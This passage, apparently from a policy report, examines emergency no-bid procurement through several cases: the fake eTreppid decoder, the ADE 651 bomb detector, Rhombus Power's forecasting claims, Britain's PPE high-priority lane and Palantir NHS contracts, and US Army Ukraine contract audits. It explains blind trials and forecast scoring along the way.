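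The volume of material makes the problem worse. A channel that broadcasts 25 frames a second shows 2.16 million frames a day. If a program wrongly detected a message in one frame in 10,000, it would report 216 false messages a day, and an analyst expecting an attack could probably find a flight number among them. Forensic Focus' *Messages of fear in hi-tech invisible ink* compares the CIA's discoveries to faces in clouds.

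Officials had seen the software only in demonstrations that Montgomery controlled. Former colleagues later told the FBI that he had rigged some of them. In one version of the trick, an employee pressed a key when given a hidden signal, which made the program seem to recognise an object.

France made the first proper check, after its national airline had flights cancelled. French officials demanded the software and gave it to their own engineers. The American reporter James Risen wrote in his book *Pay Any Price* that the French found too few pixels in the broadcasts to hold the codes Montgomery described. France could insist on a test because it had suffered from the false alarm and did not depend on the American officials who had believed it.

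Secrecy kept the failure from other buyers and the public. When NBC reported the mistake 18 months after the alert, the CIA's analysis was still classified. Tom Ridge, who had been homeland security secretary during the alert, still defended his decision. Montgomery and eTreppid had meanwhile fallen out and were suing each other over the software, and the government invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of a lawsuit if disclosure would harm national security. Risen and Eric Lichtblau reported in The New York Times in 2011 that the Air Force had signed a further $3 million contract with Montgomery's next company in 2009, years after the CIA had stopped believing him.

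When NDTV published its story, nobody had charged Montgomery over the software or ordered him to repay the money. He has denied that it was a hoax, and he sued Risen for defamation. A federal appeals court rejected the suit in 2017, largely because he had not produced the software or other evidence that it worked, which the agencies should have required before they paid.

### A bomb detector with no working parts

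The ADE 651 was a plastic grip with a swivelling antenna and no battery. Its British maker, ATSC, said that the user's static electricity powered it, and that interchangeable cards tuned it to detect explosives, drugs or other substances up to a kilometre away. James McCormick, who ran the company, had developed it from a novelty golf-ball finder that cost about $20.

Iraq bought the ADE 651 while bombers were attacking Baghdad and police needed a quick way to check cars. In 2009 the interior ministry's inspector general told The New York Times that the ministry had paid $32 million for 800 detectors, an average of $40,000 each, and $53 million for a further batch. Some cost as much as $60,000. The ministry awarded the contracts without competition. Police used the detectors at checkpoints, often instead of searching vehicles. In October 2009 suicide bombers drove about two tons of explosives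 into central Baghdad and killed 155 people. They had to pass at least one checkpoint of the kind where police normally used the detector.

Sandia National Laboratories, a US government weapons laboratory, had already tested a similar detector in 2002 and found it no better than guessing. The US Justice Department had also warned police forces about this type of product. General Jihad al-Jabiri, who ran the ministry's bomb disposal department, told The New York Times that he did not care what Sandia or the Justice Department thought. He demonstrated the device in his office with a grenade and a pistol in plain view. The antenna pointed to the weapons every time a police officer held the device but did not respond when the reporter held it, which the general said was because the reporter needed more training.

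That demonstration shows why so many users believed in the device. The antenna swung freely, so a slight tilt of the wrist could turn it. People make such movements without noticing, a phenomenon psychologists call the ideomotor effect. An officer who could see the grenade would tend to point the antenna at it, even if he was honest.

### How a blind trial exposes such a device

In a blind trial, the operator doesn't know the answer. Suppose a tester rolls a die to choose one of four identical boxes, puts an explosive in it and leaves the room. The operator comes in with an observer who doesn't know the answer either, since an observer who knew could give hints by accident. The operator picks a box and the observer records the choice. They repeat this 20 times, and nobody compares the choices with the answers until the end.

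Someone who guesses has a one-in-four chance of being right each time:

expected correct answers = number of trials × chance of a correct guess = 20 × ¼ = 5

Luck will sometimes produce more than five, so the buyer has to set a pass mark in advance. The probability of getting at least *k* right out of *n* by guessing is the sum, for every *i* from *k* to *n*, of

C(*n*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*)

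where *p* is the chance of a correct guess and C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* trials from *n*. The table compares pure guessing with an imperfect but real detector that finds the right box 60% of the time.

| Pass mark out of 20 | Chance that guessing passes | Chance that a 60% detector passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | Almost 100% |
| 8 | 10% | 98% |
| 10 | 1.4% | 87% |
| 12 | 0.1% | 60% |

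A pass mark of ten would reject almost every useless device and still accept most mediocre ones. More trials would distinguish the two more reliably. The test requires four boxes and a little explosive and takes less than a day, so an emergency is a poor reason to skip it.

Thailand's science ministry ran a test of this kind in 2010 on the GT200, a similar British wand that Thai security forces had used. The operators found the explosive in four of 20 trials. Someone guessing among four boxes would be right four or fewer times in about 41% of such tests. The wand may still have had a very slight ability to detect explosives, but not one that a soldier could safely rely on.

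A box test is only a minimum. Nearly every car at a real checkpoint is harmless, so a buyer also has to include rounds with no explosive to measure how often the device gives a false alarm. Even a detector that passes may fail in heat, dust or traffic, so armed forces also need operational testing.

None of the Iraqi officials who bought the ADE 651 exposed it as a fake. In January 2010 the BBC asked a University of Cambridge scientist to examine one of the device's cards, which contained only the kind of anti-theft tag that shops attach to goods. Britain banned exports of the device to Iraq and Afghanistan, and police arrested McCormick. In April 2013 a London jury convicted him of three counts of fraud, and the judge sentenced him to ten years in prison. An Iraqi court also jailed Jabiri for corruption, and that corruption probably explains his indifference to the tests better than wartime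 haste does.

Courts convicted the seller and a buyer, but Iraqi police were still carrying the wands in July 2016. The prime minister ordered their withdrawal that month, after a truck bomb in Baghdad killed more than 300 people.

### A company that says it can predict wars

On 29 October 2026 the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), an American watchdog group, published *How DOD Insiders Opened Doors for a Firm Selling 'Predictive' AI*, an investigation of Rhombus Power. The company says that its AI platform has forecast North Korean missile launches, Iranian attacks and clashes on the border between China and India, often weeks ahead. Its best-known claim is that the platform forecast Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. According to POGO, the chief executive, Anshu Roy, said that it had done so months ahead, "almost to the day". In a letter to Ukraine's defence minister,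 he wrote that the forecast had been accurate to within 12 hours.

News organisations repeated versions of the claim. Fortune (2024) reported that Rhombus had predicted the invasion four months in advance, with 80% certainty, for an unnamed US government client. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Ready to Get Rich off Trump’s Defense Department* said that the prediction was accurate to within a day and drew on military movements and soldiers' spending. These reports add little independent support unless someone outside the company has seen a dated copy of the forecast. Even a genuine forecast would need to be compared with other warnings from the time, since US intelligence agencies were already warning the White House about a possible invasion in the autumn of 2021.

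Roy has also claimed that about 25,000 of some 32,000 predictions in 2023 were accurate, or 78%, according to The New Republic. That could be an excellent record or a very poor one, depending on the questions. If a country launches missiles on 5% of days, a person who predicts "no launch" every morning will be right 95% of the time without predicting a single launch.

Buyers can test forecasts almost as easily as bomb detectors. An agency would write, say, 200 questions with exact deadlines, such as whether a given country will launch a missile before the end of the month. The company would submit a probability for each one, and officials would lock the answers away until the deadlines passed. Somebody outside the company would then score them. One common method, the Brier score, averages the squared gaps between forecasts and outcomes:

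score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome counts as one if the event happened and zero if it did not, and a lower score is better. A forecast of 80% for an event that happens scores 0.04, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25. One good score means little, and a buyer needs to see the misses as well as the successes, because about one in five events forecast at 80% should not happen if the company's forecasts are reliable. The agency should also score its own analysts, and a simple rule based on past frequency, on the same questions to tell whether the software adds anything.

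POGO concluded, without conducting such a test, that Rhombus often failed to deliver what it advertised. It relied on former employees, government officials, emails and military assessments. The assessments are probably the strongest evidence, because they come from the customer. Staff at one or more military commands believed that the company was using its relationships with senior leaders to make up for product failures. Military officials also repeatedly warned Rhombus personnel, including Roy, to stop going around official contracting channels.

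Many of those relationships came through advisers such as Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official and co-founder of the consultancy WestExec Advisors. When a deal with Special Operations Command was in trouble, Roy wrote to her, "I need your help getting fully funded at SOCOM", and suggested that she speak to the commander. Companies may lawfully hire well-connected advisers, but a commander may give a trusted former official's recommendation more weight than a test result from junior staff.

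A former Rhombus vice president sued the company in the summer of 2026, alleging that it had mishandled classified information to exaggerate what its products for foreign buyers could do with public data. A company spokesperson told POGO that an outside law firm had investigated and found nothing to corroborate the allegations. In that reply, the spokesperson did not say how often the forecasts were right.

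At least one official has praised the company's work on the record. In a 2019 operation called Sable Spear, Rhombus's software searched internet and dark-web data and summarised evidence for possible criminal cases. Brian Drake, then the Defense Intelligence Agency's director of AI, told reporters that the work would have been impossible without AI. But summarising evidence is a different task from predicting a war, and investigators can check a summary against its sources.

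### Whether Rhombus faced competition

The public records do not show that Rhombus won its largest known contracts through urgent direct awards. In September 2020 the Air Force's planning staff gave Rhombus an other transaction agreement with a $200 million ceiling. Federal Compass' *Air Force Award*, an entry in a commercial contract database, lists $146 million in commitments under it and describes the award as "not competed under any preference program". That may mean only that the Air Force did not reserve the work for a category such as small firms. Two months later Rhombus joined a group of companies eligible for orders under an Air Force command-and-control programme. HigherGov, another contract database, records full and open competition for that contract, with 0% of its $950 million ceiling used.

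A second $200 million contract followed in September 2025. The Pentagon described it as "a competitive acquisition" under an open call from the Small Business Innovation Research programme, in an announcement republished in ClearanceJobs' *Contracts Valued at $7.5 Million and Above*. The programme funds small firms to develop an idea and then a prototype. Once a firm has won one of these awards, agencies can give it later contracts for the same technology without another competition.

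The 2025 contract extends and commercialises technology from the prototype phase, and the open call appears from its number to date from 2019. Rhombus therefore probably competed years earlier for a much smaller award, not for the $200 million. The same day's announcement lists a later-phase contract from the same programme for Anduril, a maker of military drones and software, and calls it "a sole source acquisition". The two awards seem to have followed similar routes but have opposite labels, so a researcher who counted direct awards from the labels alone would include only Anduril's.

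The 2025 contract covers Pentagon planning and budgeting tools, not war prediction, and the Air Force committed only $2,500 when it signed. According to The New Republic, Rhombus's two main products are Guardian, which helps build budgets, and Ambient, which makes predictions. The 2020 agreement uses the name Guardian. So the $146 million is not evidence that the Air Force found the forecasts accurate. Rhombus has also done classified work, and the public cannot know how agencies awarded it or what they tested.

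### The missing rival and the missing outsider

An agency can cite urgency to make a direct award without considering rival suppliers, and secrecy keeps out independent scientists who could test the product. Either group might expose a false claim. Without them, only the seller and officials are left, and the officials may already have recommended the purchase to their superiors.

Montgomery's software fits this pattern most closely, because eTreppid had a no-bid contract and did classified work, and his claims went unchallenged until France insisted on a test. The ADE 651 fits only partly. Iraq bought it without bidding during a real emergency, but the evidence against such detectors was public, and a corrupt official had reason to ignore it. An independent test would have protected Iraqis only if someone outside Jabiri's department could have stopped the payments.

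The Rhombus case fits the pattern least well on competition, since officials classed two of the company's three known contracts as competitive. The case does involve secrecy, because outsiders can't check a forecast given to an unnamed client. Contracting officials and military assessors seem to have provided a partial safeguard by objecting internally. The public learned of their doubts because POGO obtained emails and assessments and persuaded former employees to talk.

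None of these exposures began with a bid protest or a published audit. An agency could make payment depend on a blind trial run by people outside the buying office. Testers with security clearances could run one even for a secret product. In Montgomery's case, testers could have given him unlabelled recordings from Al Jazeera and other channels, some of them twice. A working decoder should find the same message both times and none in a cookery programme. For an AI system, the agency would have to repeat the trial after major updates, with new questions each time.

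## Britain's pandemic purchasing and the NHS data platform

Britain bought personal protective equipment (PPE) in 2020 under an emergency as real as Iraq's, and auditors, judges and a public inquiry have since examined the government's emails and contract files. PPE means the masks, gloves, gowns and aprons that protect health workers from infection, so the findings about it do not concern AI. The same emergency also brought data software into the National Health Service (NHS) from Palantir, an American company that later received a direct award from Britain's Ministry of Defence.

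When Covid-19 reached Britain, the national stock of PPE was too small and partly out of date, and governments around the world were bidding for the same goods. The regulations then in force had an urgency exception much like the one in today's Procurement Act. It applied when there was no time for a normal competition, which takes at least 40 days.

Departments relied heavily on this urgency exception. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into government procurement during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020), they had signed new pandemic contracts worth £17.3 billion by 31 July 2020. They awarded £10.5 billion of this directly, without competition. Another £6.7 billion went to firms that already held framework agreements, and less than £0.2 billion went through competitive bidding. The health department and its national bodies awarded 7,477 pandemic contracts between January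 and July 2020, whereas the department had awarded 174 contracts in the whole of the previous financial year.

### How the high-priority lane worked

Over a weekend in March 2020, the government formed the PPE Cell, a team of officials from several departments, to buy equipment outside the usual NHS supply chain. It invited offers through a website, and more than 15,000 suppliers responded. Hallett (2026) chairs the public inquiry into the pandemic. Her *Module 5 Report*, which covers purchasing, describes how officials first tracked the offers in a single spreadsheet, which grew to about 1.4 million pieces of information. Many firms wrote directly to ministers, members of parliament (MPs) and senior officials, who asked the team what was happening to the offers. A senior NHS official decided to send the most promising of these to a separate mailbox. This became the high-priority lane, which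 staff at first called the VIP lane.

Ministers, MPs, peers and senior officials forwarded offers to the mailbox. A caseworker tried to contact each supplier within 24 hours, asked about its goods and helped it complete its paperwork. The team's guidance set less demanding criteria at this first stage for lane offers than for offers from the website. Technical staff then compared the supplier's documents with NHS specifications. A closing team did most of the vendor vetting and prepared the contract, and senior finance officials gave the final approval.

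Website offers went through the same later stages but often waited longer to reach them. That delay alone could cause an offer to fail, because stocks and prices changed so quickly that officials generally stopped treating offers as credible after two weeks.

The lane relied on the assumption that suppliers referred by important people were credible. According to evidence given to the inquiry, nearly two-thirds of those who referred successful offers had not checked the supplier. Max Cairnduff, who ran the lane, suggested in April 2020 that when two offers were otherwise equal, "some weighting to the VIP is helpful". The technical team rejected the idea, and he later told the inquiry that he had been wrong.

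Officials also had little time to check suppliers from either route. The National Audit Office found that officials awarded £1.5 billion in contracts to 71 suppliers before standardising financial and company checks. From April, they had to complete the checks on promising offers within four hours.

The conflict-of-interest form covered only links to the health department and its agencies. Ayanda Capital, which won a £252.5 million contract for masks, could therefore truthfully declare no conflict, even though one of its advisers had sat on a trade ministry advisory board and a trade official had vouched for him. Hallett concluded that officials should have identified and managed this risk.

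### What the success rates show

In November 2020 the National Audit Office reported that 47 of the 493 suppliers in the high-priority lane had won contracts, compared with 104 of 14,892 outside it. Suppliers in the lane were therefore about 14 times as likely to win a contract. The inquiry's later data give a ratio of about 12. Hallett's figure of 13 seems to come from rounded percentages.

| Hallett's figures | High-priority lane | Other offers |
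|---|---|---|
| Suppliers that made offers | 430 | 15,194 |
| Suppliers that won contracts | 54 (12.6%) | 160 (1.1%) |
| Contracts made directly with a manufacturer | 11% | 28% |
| Contracts with a confirmed quality problem | 21 of 117 (18%) | 19 of 257 (7%) |

The success rates alone do not prove that officials favoured weak offers. Chris Hall, a manager in the buying team, told the inquiry that lane offers were larger and more credible. If he was right, a fair process would also have accepted more of them. The contracts' later performance provides a partial test, because contracts from both routes should have turned out about equally well if officials had held them to the same standard. Lane contracts had quality problems more often, and their average unit prices were higher.

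This suggests that officials accepted weaker offers from the lane, but there are other possible explanations. Lane contracts were larger, making up 31% of the department's PPE contracts but 49% of its spending, and larger orders have more chances to go wrong. Officials also seem to have accepted lane offers earlier, when prices were higher. The evidence on price is therefore weak, and the evidence on quality is somewhat stronger.

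Of the 36 people who referred successful offers, 15 had a connection with the governing Conservative Party and none with any other party. Opposition politicians used the lane too, but officials rejected the roughly 20 suppliers that Labour's Rachel Reeves had referred. Hallett found no corruption or cronyism in the final decisions, but she found that the lane was biased towards people with government connections, because at first only ministers, their advisers and senior officials knew it existed.

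A supplier's connection to a minister could enter the process. Officials noted in their papers that the owner of Meller Designs, a fashion company, had "Michael Gove's ear". The owner was a friend of Gove, the Cabinet Office minister, and had once donated to his leadership campaign. The company won seven contracts worth about £164 million. Gove told the inquiry that he had no influence on the awards.

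Transparency International UK (2026), an anti-corruption group, responded that the inquiry's findings closely matched its own research. *Behind the Masks*, which it published in 2024, counted 135 pandemic contracts with at least three red flags each, worth £15.3 billion in total. The count covers more than PPE, and red flags alone cannot show how many of the contracts were corrupt.

### The defence that speed was necessary

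The government argued that officials had to buy immediately or lose the goods to another country. One nurse said colleagues had made protective clothing from bin bags. Matt Hancock, then health secretary, described the approach as "deal with any legal headaches later", because the main aim was to save lives. Hallett largely accepted the case for speed. She found that officials had obtained equipment at the pace and scale the crisis demanded, and that it was better to have too much than too little.

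That is a good reason to skip competition, but a much weaker reason to have the lane. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland bought in the same world market without such a lane, and an expert witness could find no equivalent in any other country. Officials argued that the lane kept influential callers from disrupting everyone else's work, but it occupied 38 of the team's 508 staff, including some of its more experienced buyers. According to an internal update from April 2020, VIP cases were "obstructing progress of more viable opportunities" with larger manufacturers.

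Speed also weakened the control on prices. The Treasury told the health department to try not to pay more than 25% above the average price, which officials calculated from the previous two weeks. In a rising market, each expensive purchase raises the average for the next one. In the extreme case, with every buyer paying the maximum, the permitted price would triple in ten weeks:

price after five fortnights = starting price × 1.25⁵ ≈ 3.05 × starting price

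Officials had little time to apply judgement instead. Only two people could approve offers below £100 million. They handled an average of four offers a day and sometimes as many as 11, each with up to a dozen technical, contractual and financial documents.

### Publication, audit and the courts

Public buyers still had to publish a notice within 30 days of a direct award during the emergency. By Hallett's figures, the health department missed that deadline for 504 of its 535 PPE awards (94%) up to early October 2020. Northern Ireland's health buyer missed it for only 7 of 48. Its record shows that prompt publication was possible in an emergency, though the buyer had far fewer notices to prepare.

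The lane closed in May 2020, and the National Audit Office reported six months later. Its report could not stop or reverse an award, but it made the success rates public and showed where records were missing. Officials had not recorded why they chose some suppliers, including some with poor vetting scores. The auditors found no evidence that ministers had taken part in purchasing decisions in the cases they examined.

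Campaigners took the government to court over both the publication of contracts and the lane. On 18 February 2021, Mr Justice Chamberlain confirmed that the health secretary had broken the 30-day rule in "a substantial number of cases" (quoted in Welch, *The Judgement is in*). The campaign group Good Law Project and the doctors' organisation EveryDoctor also challenged nine direct awards to three suppliers. In January 2022, Mrs Justice O'Farrell ruled that the lane was unlawful because officials had not treated comparable offers in the same way. Halliday and Sammour (2022), two of the claimants' barristers, quote her central point: "Dispensing with a competition does not justify arbitrary or unfair selection criteria".

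The ruling left the contracts in place. O'Farrell thought it highly likely that the same suppliers would have won under a lawful process, and she found the awards rational, even for equipment that did not meet NHS requirements. The health department told PoliticsHome that all the contracts had gone through sufficient financial and technical checks. According to Monckton Chambers' *Judgment*, the court had earlier refused permission to challenge the use of the urgency exception itself. The case therefore never tested whether competition had been impossible. It matters for later direct awards because officials who skip competition must still choose fairly when more than one firm could do the work.

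### Gowns whose sterility nobody had shown

PPE Medpro, a fairly new company that came through the lane, agreed in 2020 to supply 25 million sterile gowns for £122 million. The contract required that no more than one gown in a million should be non-sterile. A buyer cannot realistically check this by sampling, because testing a gown destroys its sterility. Even if every sampled gown passed, the department would need a sample of about three million to be 95% confident:

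(1 − 0.000001)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* ≈ 3,000,000

Manufacturers therefore have to prove that the sterilisation process works. *Secretary of State for Health and Social Care v PPE Medpro* (Cockerill, 2025) sets out the method for gowns sterilised by radiation. The manufacturer measures how many microbes are on the product before sterilisation, then uses a table to find the dose that should leave one item in 100 non-sterile. It gives 100 samples that dose and tests them. The same table then gives the higher dose needed to reduce the rate to one in a million.

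Medpro never produced evidence that anyone had done this work for its gowns, but a health department team had reviewed the company's documents and called the offer "technically approved". Medpro argued that this approval barred the department from complaining. The court ruled that approving the documents had not changed what the contract required, and awarded the department the full price. The detailed contract terms protected the department after its own checks had failed. An agency buying AI in a hurry could similarly protect itself by specifying in the contract the performance standards and the evidence required to show they are met.

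The department had also made mistakes. According to the High Court's judgment summary, *Department of Health and Social Care v PPE Medpro Limited* (2025), the department had an agent who could have inspected the gowns in China. It inspected them only after they reached Britain and rejected them in December 2020, too late for the rejection to be valid. It could still claim the price as damages, but it lost a claim for more than £8 million in storage costs. Its evidence for those costs was a spreadsheet with few supporting documents, and its witness did not know how the spreadsheet had been compiled.

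The judgment came on 1 October 2025, about five years after the gowns arrived. Civil Service World's *DHSC wins £122m case against peer-backed PPE firm* reported that a spokesperson for Doug Barrowman, a businessman linked to the company, called it a "whitewash" and said Medpro had shown the gowns to be sterile. The government has struggled to collect the money. Jones (2026) reported in *Mone and Barrowman sued personally as liquidators chase PPE Medpro millions* that Medpro's liquidators had sued Barrowman, his wife (the peer Michelle Mone), and nine other people and companies. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry is withholding its chapter on Medpro to protect criminal investigations, according to its *Module 5 'In Brief' summary* (2026).

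### Why most of the money was lost

Hallett reports that the UK government wrote off £9.9 billion of unused PPE. The UK government's *Government Response to the Final Report of the Covid Counter Fraud Commissioner* (2026) gives a different measure of pandemic losses, estimating £10.9 billion of fraud and error across all support schemes. By March 2026 the government had recovered £1.8 billion of the £10.9 billion, according to Public Finance's *Loss adjustment* (2026).

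Fraud in PPE purchasing accounts for a small part of either sum. The health department estimated that it had lost £256 million this way and had recovered about £63 million by December 2024. Tom Hayhoe, the counter-fraud commissioner, reported a year later that legal claims worth £325 million against PPE suppliers were continuing. He agreed that the department should drop claims worth £762 million because it was unlikely to win them. The UK government's *Covid fraud cost UK taxpayer £10.9 billion, reveals independent report* lists weak accountability, poor data and poor contracting as the main causes he found across all the schemes. Prosecutors in England and Wales told Hallett that they knew of only one criminal investigation into PPE purchasing, into Medpro.

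The high-priority lane cannot explain most of the write-off either. Its contracts cost £4.2 billion, so even if all of the equipment had been useless, more than half of the £9.9 billion would remain. Much of the waste came from ordering too much, because officials did not know how much PPE hospitals already had and at first bought as though they had none.

### From a £1 contract to a £330 million platform

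Palantir offered software, called Foundry, that could help with this lack of information. Foundry combines data from separate computer systems so that staff can search and analyse it together. In March 2020 the NHS began using it for a new Covid-19 data store, under a £1 emergency contract.

Louis Mosley, a senior executive at Palantir's British subsidiary, told the inquiry that data on critical equipment had been scattered across thousands of systems or collected by hand. Hallett credits new data systems, including Foundry, with improving stock management as the pandemic went on. Her finding is some evidence that the software was useful, but she did not measure its effect or compare it with a rival product.

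Even a £1 contract can lead to lock-in, because much of the cost of adopting a data platform comes from connecting other systems to it, training staff and building tools that run on it. But a price that low looks almost free of risk, and it avoids controls that depend on a contract's value. The Cabinet Office, for example, normally reviewed contracts worth £10 million or more.

In December 2020 the NHS signed a two-year contract with Palantir, worth about £23 million, that also allowed uses beyond Covid. Two months later the news site openDemocracy, with the legal campaign group Foxglove, went to court, arguing that the NHS should first have assessed the effects on privacy and consulted the public. In March 2021 the government agreed not to extend Palantir's work beyond the pandemic without consultation, and the case ended without a ruling. The challenge produced a concession within about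 three months of the contract, much faster than the case against the lane. However, the challenge was about patients' data, and no court considered whether another supplier could have done the work.

NHS England later held a competition for a permanent successor, the Federated Data Platform, which connects data from hospitals and local health bodies. In November 2023 it awarded a group led by Palantir a seven-year contract worth up to £330 million.

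The evidence that the emergency contract helped Palantir win is circumstantial but fairly persuasive. By the time it won, the company had worked with NHS data for more than three years, and NHS staff had built tools on Foundry. A rival would have had to persuade the NHS to replace tools that already worked. In June 2023, before announcing the winner, NHS England also awarded Palantir an uncompeted contract worth about £25 million to keep the existing tools running and move them to the new platform.

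NHS England replied that it had chosen the supplier through a fair and open competition. The Pentagon's cloud orders were different, because officials there used the cost of switching as a reason to avoid competition altogether. Palantir's experience may also have improved its bid, which would be a legitimate reason to choose it. To separate merit from lock-in, an auditor would need the bidders' scores and an estimate of how much of Palantir's lead came from its earlier NHS work.

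Mosley told the inquiry that government should adopt a "Common Operating System" for emergency purchasing to connect its many existing systems. This closely resembles what his company sells. Hallett recommended that, by July 2029, governments across the UK have digital purchasing systems that can exchange data, but did not name a supplier. Data exchange could reduce lock-in if it also lets the NHS move its data and tools to another company's product.

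### What the Procurement Act changed

The Procurement Act 2023 now requires authorities to publish a notice before making a direct award. This is probably the Act's most useful reform, because rivals and journalists could question an award before any money is paid. Authorities in England, Wales and Northern Ireland must also assess conflicts of interest and publish notices on a central digital platform. A new Procurement Review Unit can investigate breaches and recommend changes.

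Hallett doubts that the platform alone will make officials publish on time. Scotland had used a single platform for years, but its main health buyer still published 59 of 74 PPE notices late. She recommends software that collects the information automatically and an explicit rule against any future high-priority lane.

The act might not have applied to Palantir's first contract. Its main duties apply only above a minimum contract value, and the £1 price was far below it. Officials have to include the cost of any options to extend when they estimate a contract's value. But a cheap trial without such options could still fall outside the rules, even if staff come to depend on the software before the first competition.

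## Audits of the US Army's urgent contracts

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the US Army had to buy weapons, ammunition and services for Ukraine quickly and replace equipment it had given away. The Pentagon's Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG) later audited this buying at several stages, from choosing suppliers to paying invoices. Few buyers have had their urgent contracts examined so often, so the audits show fairly clearly which checks Army officials kept up under pressure and which they neglected. These were not AI purchases, but some of the same offices also buy the Army's software.

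### Thirteen contracts without competition

DoD OIG's *Audit of the Army’s Award of Noncompetitive Contracts in Support of Ukraine* (2024) covers the first year of the war. Excluding small purchases made under simplified procedures, the auditors found 21 noncompetitive contracts with Ukraine-related work, worth $2.72 billion. They read the files for 13 of these, worth $1.26 billion, from five Army contracting offices, and interviewed the contracting officers. They found that the officers had been justified in skipping competition in all 13 cases.

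That is a good result, even for a small sample. Suppose three of the 21 contracts had been unjustified and the auditors had picked their 13 at random. The chance of missing all three would have been about 4%:

(8 × 7 × 6) ÷ (21 × 20 × 19) ≈ 0.042

If only one contract was unjustified, the audit had a 38% chance of missing it. The 13 contracts also accounted for less than half of the money.

"Justified" here means that a direct award was lawful. It does not necessarily mean that competition was impossible. In December 2022 Congress passed a law that let the Pentagon use noncompetitive awards to supply allies and partners in support of Ukraine without showing that a competition would have taken too long. The law came late in the period the auditors studied, so it probably affected few of the contracts.

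The paperwork was much worse than the decisions.

| What the officers had to do | Contracts on which they did not |
|---|---|
| Publish the written justification | 10 of 13 |
| Name the legal exception in the contract | 4 of 13 |
| Get the justification approved before seeking an offer or making the award | 3 of 13 |
| Attach the previous justification when following up an earlier direct award | 3 of 13 |

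DoD OIG classed all of these as administrative errors that did not affect the validity of the awards. That may be legally correct, but it understates the failure to publish the justification, because rivals and journalists can't easily question an award without it. Britain's health department also failed to meet publication requirements for its PPE contracts.

Each justification has to state what the agency will do to remove barriers to competition next time, and the official who approves the next direct award is supposed to check whether the agency did it. When the earlier justification is missing, the official can't check it, so an office can promise a competition every year without holding one.

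Some of the late approvals may have been honest mistakes. Federal rules allow officials to approve an urgent justification up to 30 days after the award, and the auditors accepted approvals made within that time. The Army's own rules require an approved justification before an office sends out a noncompetitive solicitation, so an officer who knew only the federal rule could easily break the Army's.

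Officials told the auditors that they had overlooked some requirements and been unaware of others. DoD OIG recommended training and a quality control tool. The Army partly agreed, but said it already required electronic contract files with an index of every document a noncompetitive award needs, and already trained its staff to use them. The auditors noted that the errors had happened despite these measures, and they left the recommendation unresolved.

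### Work that starts before the price is settled

Even a direct award takes time, because the two sides have to negotiate a price. In an emergency, the Army can postpone that negotiation by signing an undefinitized contract. The supplier starts work at once under a ceiling price, and the two sides agree on the final price and terms later, which officials call definitization. DoD OIG's *Audit of the Army’s Management of Undefinitized Contract Actions* (2025) describes such contracts as an essential tool for getting equipment out quickly. Pentagon rules normally allow 180 days to reach a final agreement and limit how much of the ceiling price the Army can commit before then.

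The arrangement moves risk from the supplier to the buyer. In a hypothetical example, a firm expects a job to cost $80 million and wants a 10% profit. If the Army fixes the price before work starts, it pays $88 million. If materials then cost more than expected and the job costs $95 million, the firm loses $7 million.

Now suppose the firm starts work under a ceiling of $120 million and has spent $50 million by the time negotiators agree a price. Both sides can see that the rest of the work will cost $45 million. The firm will hardly accept a price below costs it has already paid:

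price = costs so far + expected remaining costs + profit = 50 + 45 + 9.5 = $104.5 million

The Army pays $16.5 million more for the same work because it has absorbed the overrun. It also pays the firm full profit on the first $50 million, although profit is partly a reward for risk and the firm took little risk on that part. Under Pentagon rules, contracting officers are supposed to account for the lower risk. If the officer in the example cuts the profit on those past costs to 4%, the price falls by $3 million.

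| Invented example, $ million | Price fixed first | Price fixed late | Price fixed late, lower profit on past costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual cost | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Price the Army pays | 88 | 104.5 | 101.5 |
| Supplier's profit or loss | −7 | 9.5 | 6.5 |

Late pricing can also favour the buyer. If the job had cost only $70 million, the late price would have been $77 million and the Army would have saved $11 million. A firm that has to set a fixed price in the first weeks of a war will also raise it to cover unknown costs. An undefinitized contract can therefore be sensible when nobody can predict the costs. Delay is the problem, because the supplier spends more of the estimated cost each month before the price is set and has little reason to limit that spending.

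DoD OIG (2025) found that Army officials had mismanaged 18 of 24 undefinitized contracts for Ukraine, worth $6.2 billion. Officials often missed the 180-day limit for settling final terms, and on 7 of 13 contracts they did not adjust the supplier's profit as they should have (the $3 million step in the example).

According to the trade news site ExecutiveGov, the auditors traced the problems to the contracting officers' practices. The officers set unrealistic timetables for agreeing a price, disagreed about when the period for doing so began, and used an outdated form to work out the government's profit target. They also failed to use their powers to set the price themselves or withhold payments when suppliers were slow.

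The need to start quickly explains very little of these problems, because most of them arose after the suppliers had begun work, when the Army had months to negotiate. The use of an old form had nothing to do with the war. Direct awards may have played some part, since an officer will hesitate to withhold money from the only firm that can make something Ukraine needs.

The Army accepted this audit more readily than the first. By 17 January 2025, the date of the report, it had agreed to act on all 14 recommendations or proposed ways to do so, but the auditors had not yet verified any of the changes. Robert Storch, the inspector general, said that undefinitized contracts "require particularly diligent oversight to protect taxpayer resources". President Trump dismissed him and more than a dozen other inspectors general a week after the report's date. The inspector general's office has continued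 to publish critical audits of the Army.

### Deliveries, invoices and too few staff

DoD OIG (2024) found that between February and July 2023, Army staff did not properly review invoices totalling $20 million on a contract to maintain equipment for Ukraine, although they knew the requirements. The auditors identified almost $30,000 in improper payments for labour, about 0.15% of the total, but the Army could not be sure that the rest of the money had bought work, equipment and travel that met the contract.

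The results were better for goods. DoD OIG's *Audit of the U.S. Army’s Processes for Providing Supplies and Equipment* (2025) covers purchases between March 2022 and September 2024 under the Ukraine Security Assistance Initiative, a fund that pays for military aid. Army officials carried out their quality checks on all seven contracts the auditors examined, the best result for any type of check in these audits.

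DoD OIG found problems with five Army ammunition contracts. The Army had paid $20.5 million more for some ammunition than the price in its umbrella contract. Supplies reached Ukraine's forces up to 18 months late, and $907 million worth of ordered ammunition had not arrived at all. The Army could save or redirect that money by cancelling the orders or finding other suppliers. It had also failed to collect $1.1 million in compensation for late deliveries that it was owed under two of the contracts.

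The auditors called the $20.5 million "potential waste". Their caution is reasonable because ammunition was scarce and some of the extra cost may have been the going rate. The delays are more telling. The longest was about twice as long as the Pentagon's typical competition for a large contract, though the average delay was shorter. A competition would not have added ammunition factories, but when factories are the bottleneck, choosing a supplier a few months sooner may not speed up delivery.

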